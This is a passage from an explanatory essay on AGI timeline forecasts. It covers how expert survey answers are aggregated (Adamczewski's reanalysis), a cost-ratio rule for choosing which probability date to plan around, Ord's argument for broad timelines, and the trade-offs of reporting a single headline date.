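All the methods except averaging the dates give nearly the same 50 percent date. For the 80 percent date, however, taking the median gives 46 years and averaging the probabilities gives 368. The optimist and the moderate are both practically certain that AGI will have arrived long before then, but their combined contribution only brings the average to 67 percent. The average doesn't reach 80 percent until the sceptic's probability reaches 40 percent, at 368 years.

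The close agreement at 50 percent is partly luck. If the moderate's date were 100 years away instead of 20, the median would be 100 years and averaging the probabilities would give about 74 years. But the real survey had hundreds of people with views between the extremes, and the choice of method made little difference to its 50 percent dates. Adamczewski found that taking medians, with more flexible curves, gave 50 percent dates for HLMI and FAOL very similar to those Grace and colleagues published.

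Surveys differ in how they combine respondents' forecasts into a single date. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the date given by its median expert, while AI Impacts reports the date at which the average of respondents' probabilities reaches 50 percent. This difference in method may have little effect on 50 percent dates, but it could make a comparison of 80 or 90 percent dates badly misleading.

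### Adamczewski's reanalysis

The mean of the dates can be badly misleading, as the AI Impacts data shows. Adamczewski calculated that, among people asked for years, the mean 50 percent date for FAOL was about 784,000 years away, while the median was 70 years away. Three answers of "never" could explain nearly all of that mean. Each counts as 100 million years, so three among about 390 answers would add roughly 770,000 years to it.

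Averaging the probabilities avoids the problem. A respondent who says "never" contributes a probability of practically zero for every year anyone cares about, whether the organisers record her answer as 100 million years or a billion.

Adamczewski's reanalysis makes four main changes. He combines the HLMI and FAOL answers, fits curves that pass exactly through each respondent's three points, takes the median of the curves instead of the average, and shows how widely individual opinions vary.

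He objects that the gamma curves sometimes misrepresent what people said. A gamma distribution has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a respondent's points exactly but usually not all three. The fitting rule makes this worse by treating a gap of five percentage points as equally serious anywhere on the curve. Moving from 94 to 99 percent cuts the chance of a longer wait from 6 percent to 1 percent, which is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50 to 55 percent.

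Suppose a respondent gives 10, 50 and 90 percent dates that are 5, 20 and 500 years away. The best gamma curve under this rule matches the first two dates and is barely affected by the third. It reaches 90 percent after little more than 50 years and is practically at 100 percent by 500 years, although the respondent gave a one in ten chance of a longer wait.

Adamczewski found real cases like this. One respondent gave a 90 percent chance of arrival within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98 percent, which cut the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to one in 5,000. He estimates that more than 15 percent of the fits were extremely poor. In the worst fits, the error was at the 10 or 90 percent point, never at the 50 percent point.

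Surprisingly, the combined curve barely moved when Adamczewski tried a better fitting rule, several other standard distributions and his own flexible curves. He suggests this is because most of the original fits were acceptable, but admits he doesn't fully understand it. Outsiders can see the fitted flexible curves but can't check every detail, because the mathematics behind them is proprietary. This isn't a serious problem for his conclusions, since the flexible curves make so little difference.

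The other changes matter more. Adamczewski combines the two questions by resampling the FAOL answers so that both questions count equally, although more than twice as many people answered the HLMI question. The resulting curve reaches 20 percent in 2048, 50 percent in 2073 and 80 percent in 2103. Its 50 percent date falls between the published dates of 2047 for HLMI and 2116 for FAOL.

The combined 80 percent date, 2103, is earlier than both of the dates that averaging the probabilities had given, 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. Mixing two groups can't do this by itself. It happens mainly because the median gives less influence to the most doubtful people, as in the example with three respondents. Adamczewski notes that taking the median always produced a more confident forecast than averaging.

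He rates the median's effect on the numbers as high but his confidence that it is an improvement as "very low". He chose it because it gives the same result whether he combines dates or probabilities. A respondent's curve has reached 30 percent by 2040 if and only if her 30 percent date is 2040 or earlier, so the same respondents meet both conditions. This consistency is convenient, but it doesn't make the forecast more accurate.

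The geometric mean of odds was not an easy alternative either. Many respondents' curves are at practically 0 or 100 percent in any given year, and a single zero makes the combined probability zero. Adamczewski tried replacing the most extreme values with milder ones, but the result then depended heavily on the cutoffs he chose. Cutoffs of around 10 and 90 percent gave roughly the same curve as the ordinary average, so by this comparison the published method treats a forecast of 1 percent much like one of 10 percent. That seems too crude to him, since the survey itself asks people for their 10 and 90 percent dates.

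His case for combining HLMI and FAOL is stronger than it first appears. He argues that anyone who separates them because their answers differ should also separate the answers by the form of the question. AI Impacts would then have four groups of answers and no single date for either milestone. The published date of 2047 already combines two groups whose dates are 17 years apart.

Still, people who got different forms of the HLMI question saw the same definition, so an average of their answers is at least a forecast of one event. That may not be true of an average that combines HLMI and FAOL answers. In *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts welcomed the report and its "several improvements", but Portfolio gives separate HLMI and FAOL dates for the 2024 survey.

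Adamczewski also recommends against reducing the survey to a 50 percent date. He prefers to summarize it by saying that experts think full automation is unlikely (20 percent) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80 percent) be feasible by 2103. This range shows that the experts are very unsure, which a reader couldn't tell from "2073" alone.

The disadvantage is that the 80 percent date depends heavily on a method he has little confidence in. If he had averaged the probabilities, that date would have been later, perhaps by centuries. The 50 percent date is less sensitive to the method, though it leaves out more. A newspaper that follows his advice should therefore say that the dates come from the median of the experts' curves.

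Adamczewski is much more confident about showing the range of individual opinion. In a quarter of the respondents' curves, the chance of full automation by 2048 was below 1 percent, and in another quarter it was above 60 percent. By 2103, the middle half of the curves ranged from 25 to 100 percent. He concedes that some of this spread comes from the wording of the questions, so a purist might call expert opinion "undefined or unstable" instead of divided.

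## When another date matters more than the 50 percent date

A survey's 50 percent date is the best date to plan for only if preparing a year too early is as bad as preparing a year too late. A health ministry worried about AI that could help design a pathogen would probably consider preparing too late much worse.

### Which date to prepare for

Suppose a planner has to choose the date by which she will be ready for AGI. If AGI comes first, each year until she is ready costs her u. If she is ready first, each year of waiting costs her e, for staff and equipment she doesn't need yet. F(t) is the probability that AGI has arrived by time t.

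To find the best date, she can ask what happens if she moves it slightly later. There is a probability F(t) that AGI has already arrived, in which case the delay costs her u per year. Otherwise the delay saves her e per year. She should keep moving the date later until the expected cost of delay equals the expected saving:

u × F(t) = e × (1 − F(t))

Rearranging this gives

F(t) = e/(e + u)

If a year of being unprepared is as bad as a year of being ready too early, she should be ready by the 50 percent date. If it is nine times as bad, the fraction is 1/10, so she should be ready by the 10 percent date. In the invented forecast, the 10 percent date is 3.6 years away and the 50 percent date is 10 years away.

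| Cost of a year late, compared with a year early | Be ready when the chance of arrival reaches | Date in the invented forecast |
|---|---|---|
| One-ninth | 90% | 27.9 years away |
| Equal | 50% | 10 years away |
| 2 times | 33% | 7.1 years away |
| 4 times | 20% | 5.1 years away |
| 9 times | 10% | 3.6 years away |
| 19 times | 5% | 2.7 years away |
| 99 times | 1% | 1.6 years away |

A planner who is sure that being late is much worse than being early doesn't need to know the exact ratio. Raising it from 9 to 19 moves the date by less than a year, while raising it from 1, where the two are equally bad, to 4 makes the date almost five years earlier.

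Using the wrong date can more than double a planner's expected loss. If the ratio is 9 and she gets ready by the median, she is unprepared for an average of 2.1 years and ready too early by an average of 5.9. If she uses the 10 percent date, those averages become about five weeks and 10.3 years. If a year of early readiness counts as one unit of loss and a year unprepared counts as nine, using the earlier date reduces her expected loss from 24.6 units to 11.2, even though she will probably spend many years waiting.

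### What the rule leaves out

The rule assumes that preparations last. Suppose they work for only five years, because AI systems change so much, and she can make them only once. She should then cover the five years when AGI is most likely to arrive, which in the invented forecast run from 3.3 to 8.3 years away. AGI has only about a one in three chance of arriving in that period, and a 19 percent chance of arriving in the five years after the median. No single date protects her well, so she would do better to find preparations she can keep renewing.

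AGI may also do all its damage on arrival, in which case being a month late would be as bad as being ten years late. The planner should then look at the chance that AGI arrives in the coming year, given that it hasn't arrived yet. If the damage is as bad as being ready twenty years too early, she should be ready when that chance reaches one in twenty, which happens after about 2.7 years in the invented forecast.

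The date in the rule is also the deadline for preparations. If it takes five years to pass a law and train inspectors, a planner who needs them in 3.6 years should have started already. Sarma and colleagues accept that many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time on the shortest credible timelines. They advise starting immediately and giving priority to whatever people can do quickly.

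The hardest part is estimating the harm from being unprepared (u) and from preparing too early (e). Sarma and colleagues give the usual argument for preparing early, that a government caught unprepared could face dangerous systems without safeguards, while one that prepared too soon would still have useful experts and testing facilities. This implies that u is large and e is small. But they also give reasons to think that e is larger than it looks. Money spent on a speculative danger isn't available for present ones, and premature regulation may favour large companies that can afford to comply. It can also deter researchers from attempting inventions, and there is no way to count how many.

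They add that people could use this asymmetry to justify almost any precaution, since there is always some catastrophe it might prevent. The rule doesn't resolve this objection, because it only gives a date for a preparation that someone has already decided to make and can't be used to judge whether the preparation is worthwhile.

A government may need several dates, because the consequences of acting too early or too late differ from one policy to another. Sarma and colleagues think security policies should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines, since building testing facilities too soon does much less harm than being surprised by a dangerous capability. They would fund research and training continuously, whatever the forecast. Help for displaced workers can wait for signs of displacement, but it depends on unemployment insurance and retraining programmes that take years to set up.

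### Two readers of the 2023 survey

The 2023 AI Impacts survey put the chance of HLMI at 10 percent by 2027 and 50 percent by 2047. Of two readers who accepted this forecast, one who thought being late was nine times as bad as being early would have aimed to be ready by 2027, and one who thought they were equally bad would have aimed for 2047. The gap is wider for full automation of labor, where the corresponding dates are 2037 and 2116.

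A reader with a ratio of 4 would have used 2031, the 20 percent date for HLMI. That is much closer to the cautious reader's date than to the published median of 2047, so the median is a poor guide even for a moderately cautious reader.

One weakness of the 2027 date is that it depends heavily on the minority who expect HLMI very soon. Both it and the 50 percent date also vary with the form of the question. Going by the median answers Adamczewski tabulates, the cautious reader would have to be ready by 2028 or 2033, depending on the form, and a reader planning around the 50 percent date by 2043 or 2063.

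### Ord's case for broad timelines

Toby Ord would advise both readers to plan for a range of dates. In *Broad Timelines*, which he posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in March 2026, he argues that people should adopt a broad distribution instead of trying to decide whether timelines are short or long. He doesn't set a minimum width, but he counts Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval as broad, and Ord's own is about four times as wide. By that standard, the invented forecast is towards the narrow end of what he would think reasonable.

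Ord's first argument is that well-informed people disagree. Someone with a narrow forecast has to think it very unlikely that experts whose forecasts fall outside her range see things more clearly than she does, and Ord doesn't think that confidence is justified. He suggests a mixture of the 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil as a decent starting point.

A rough version of this mixture shows what disagreement does to a plan. The three medians for automating 99 percent of remote jobs were 4, 13 and 40 years. If each forecast had the same spread as the invented one, and a planner gave them equal weight, the results would be:

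| | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle forecaster alone | 4.7 years away | 13 years away | 36 years away |
| All three, equally weighted | 2.5 years away | 13 years away | 64 years away |

Taking the other two forecasters into account leaves the median unchanged but almost halves the time to the 10 percent date. A planner who looks only at medians would think the disagreement made no difference.

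This argument is strongest for non-experts who have no good way to tell which expert is right. It's weaker for a forecaster who has evidence the others lack or can point to a mistake in their reasoning. It also doesn't settle how much weight each expert deserves, though equal weights are convenient. If all three experts share a mistaken assumption, even the mixture may be too narrow.

Ord's second argument is that individual experts are also very unsure. He imagines explaining Kokotajlo's distribution to a sensible policymaker, who concludes that AGI could come anytime from next year to six presidential terms from now, with a one in five chance that it falls outside even that range. Ord thinks this is a much better summary than "4 years", Kokotajlo's median at the time, which almost everyone would take to mean three to five years.

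He warns against two misuses of the uncertainty. One is picking whichever credible date is most convenient, like a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20 percent chance of erupting next year and acts as if it won't. The other is waiting for experts to agree, which may not happen until AGI is almost here and only blunt responses remain.

People who plan around one date may also misjudge the world AGI will arrive in. If it comes in 2028, the leading companies and the American president will probably be the same as now. By 2035 there could be different leading companies, high unemployment from AI or a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs imports. Ord told Wiblin (2026) that a European alternative to the American AI projects would be pointless if AGI were two years away, but could be the most important thing to work on if it were ten. A planner who used only her median would act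 on one of these answers and ignore the other.

Ord therefore wants governments to do more to prepare for an early arrival, but thinks people who already work on AI risk may be neglecting slow projects, such as founding a research field. He guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after they account for the chance that AI arrives first.

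### Whether to concentrate on early arrival

One reader of the essay agreed that distributions should be broad but replied that most people should still focus on short timelines, because their work does more good if AI arrives early. He argued that less will have changed by then, so it's easier to see what to do now, and that the danger will be greater and fewer people will have worked on it. He also expected people to think more practically about the near future. He put the chance of full automation of AI research at 25 percent within two and a half years and 50 percent within five.

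This is a reasonable argument, and a broad distribution doesn't refute it. But how much extra leverage it needs depends on the probability of early arrival. Suppose one project helps only if AI arrives within five years and another helps only if it arrives later. If p is the chance of early arrival, the first project is better when its leverage exceeds the second's by a factor of more than

(1 − p)/p

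The factor is 4 with Ord's one-in-five chance and 1 with the reader's 50 percent, so at 50 percent any advantage is enough. Much of their disagreement may therefore be about probabilities, but they are also forecasting different milestones. Ord's transformative AI has to be powerful enough to take over the world, and it could arrive some years after AI research is fully automated.

The reader also claimed that work for short timelines is usually still useful if timelines turn out to be long. If the first project were half as valuable as the second in the later futures, the factor needed with Ord's probability would fall from 4 to 2. Another reader doubted that such work is harmless, because AI companies use the possibility of an early arrival to justify pushing ahead. That is a serious objection to building more powerful AI in the name of safety, but it hardly applies to designing better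 safety tests.

The claim about leverage is also open to question. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note published two months before Ord's essay, compares scenarios in which AI research is fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. It includes the usual reasons for expecting more leverage on short timelines, but adds that longer timelines give people time to learn and gather resources. The effective altruism community, a movement that has put a lot of money and effort into AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25 percent a year. Growth at those rates from 2027 to 2035 would multiply its resources by two to six.

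Forethought also estimates that, if people avoid an AI takeover, the future would be worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027, mainly because a very early arrival makes it more likely that a few people will seize power. At the top of that range, someone who could reduce the risk of takeover by one percentage point on the 2035 timeline would do more good on the 2027 timeline only if they could reduce the risk there by more than 1.5 points. Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers might manage this, but that funders probably have more leverage on medium timelines because spending large sums well takes time. For people trying to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, it favours focusing on timelines of ten years or more.

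The note is explicitly rough, and some of its estimates are contentious. It puts a lower value on arrival in 2045, largely because China would probably have more influence by then. Its most useful result, that leverage depends on a person's skills and resources, doesn't rely on the exact figures. That result supports the reader's advice for some of the people he had in mind, but not for "most people" without further argument. The reader himself acknowledged that work on making the future better might have more leverage on long timelines.

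Ord's position is closer to the reader's than it first appears. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded that July, he agrees that short-timeline work is more concrete and more neglected, but rejects the advice to work only on projects that produce results within a year or two. He would like people to specialise, so that somebody covers each plausible period without everyone having to hedge. They still disagree over how many people should work on each period, which depends partly on what people are doing already. Ord believes people in the field are hedging strongly against early arrival, though he admits it's hard to know. A third reader disagreed, saying he had seen almost no research on how to solve problems other than alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) on short timelines.

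### Planning with scenarios

Sarma and colleagues recommend using forecasts to build scenarios, not to optimise plans around a particular date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is, because it is plausible and would matter a great deal. Sarma and colleagues want governments to treat the early arrival of AGI the same way, and to look for measures that would be useful whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050.

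This is good advice for choosing what to think about, but it can't replace probabilities altogether. A government that can fund only some of its plans still has to decide which scenarios to prepare for. The survey's HLMI figures could supply both the scenarios and rough odds. One scenario might be HLMI by 2027, which respondents gave a 10 percent chance. Another might be HLMI around 2047, and a third might be no HLMI before 2110, which has about a 20 percent chance.

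Sarma and colleagues also propose specifying in advance which developments should make planners reconsider. Their two examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI substantially automating more than half of AI research. If either happened, planners would have to revise any plan that assumed a long timeline.

The first trigger could be met around the end of 2027. METR's longest 80 percent time horizon in May 2026 was a little over three hours. Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is 4.7 doublings away, or about 19 months if the horizon doubles every four months. This estimate assumes that the trend continues and that success on four out of five tasks is enough, though the trigger's wording doesn't specify a success rate. The second trigger is also ambiguous, because people could measure the share of research by tasks, hours or importance.

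Later in the same paper, Sarma and colleagues warn against treating such indicators as "trip wires" that automatically set off a response. AI has passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years without dramatic changes in policy. People argue about what each result means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee. The two pieces of advice are compatible if a trigger leads only to a review. But a review is easy to postpone, so it would help to set a deadline and name the person who must hold it.

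### The case for a single headline date

50 percent dates are still worth publishing. Planners need different dates because a wrong forecast would affect them differently, but a forecaster can't know how it would affect every reader. The median at least lets readers compare her view with other people's, and for many older forecasts it is the only figure available.

It also shows how opinion is moving. Sarma and colleagues rate specific predicted dates as a weak signal, but the general shift towards earlier dates across surveys, prediction markets and models as a strong one. A reader can learn from that shift without trusting any of the dates, as long as the forecasters keep using the same statistic for the same milestone.

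The median is also less sensitive to guesses about unlikely outcomes. If the spread in the invented forecast were 1.0 instead of 0.8, the median would still be 10 years, but the 90 percent date would move from 27.9 years to 36. Kokotajlo's 80 percent interval for superintelligence has run from 2027 to 2195, and Lifland's from 2028 to 2165. The 30-year gap between those late dates probably doesn't reflect a real difference of opinion. This argument is weaker against the 10 percent date, which would move only from 3.6 years to 2.8, although that difference would matter to someone with less than four years to prepare.

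The 10 percent date would be a bad choice for the headline. A well-calibrated forecaster who publicised only her 10 percent dates would see nine out of ten of them pass without the event, and the public would soon stop listening. Ord says most people already treat a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened. One reader of his essay thought that leaders in AI should choose a conservative date in public to protect their credibility. Another replied that they should warn people about an earlier danger even if it is less than 50 percent likely.

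A single headline date can also affect what it predicts. Sarma and colleagues point out that Moore's Law, the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, became partly self-fulfilling because the chip industry planned around it. An early date for AGI might similarly attract money and researchers and bring AGI closer, while a late one might make governments complacent.

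The main objection is to using the 50 percent date alone. When a reader asked Ord how to explain a distribution to friends who don't think in statistics, Ord suggested telling them that, according to leading forecasters, the milestone will probably arrive by 2040 and could arrive before 2030. Another reader proposed giving the 25, 50 and 75 percent dates, as American colleges do with the test scores of the students they admit, but the first reader thought three numbers would confuse most people he knew.

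Reporting both the 10 percent date and the median seems a fair compromise. The median keeps the forecast comparable with others, and the 10 percent date helps people for whom acting too late is a greater danger than acting too early. Adamczewski's 20 and 80 percent dates show the uncertainty well, but they omit the median, which most other forecasts include. For the 2023 survey, a newspaper could report a 10 percent chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047.
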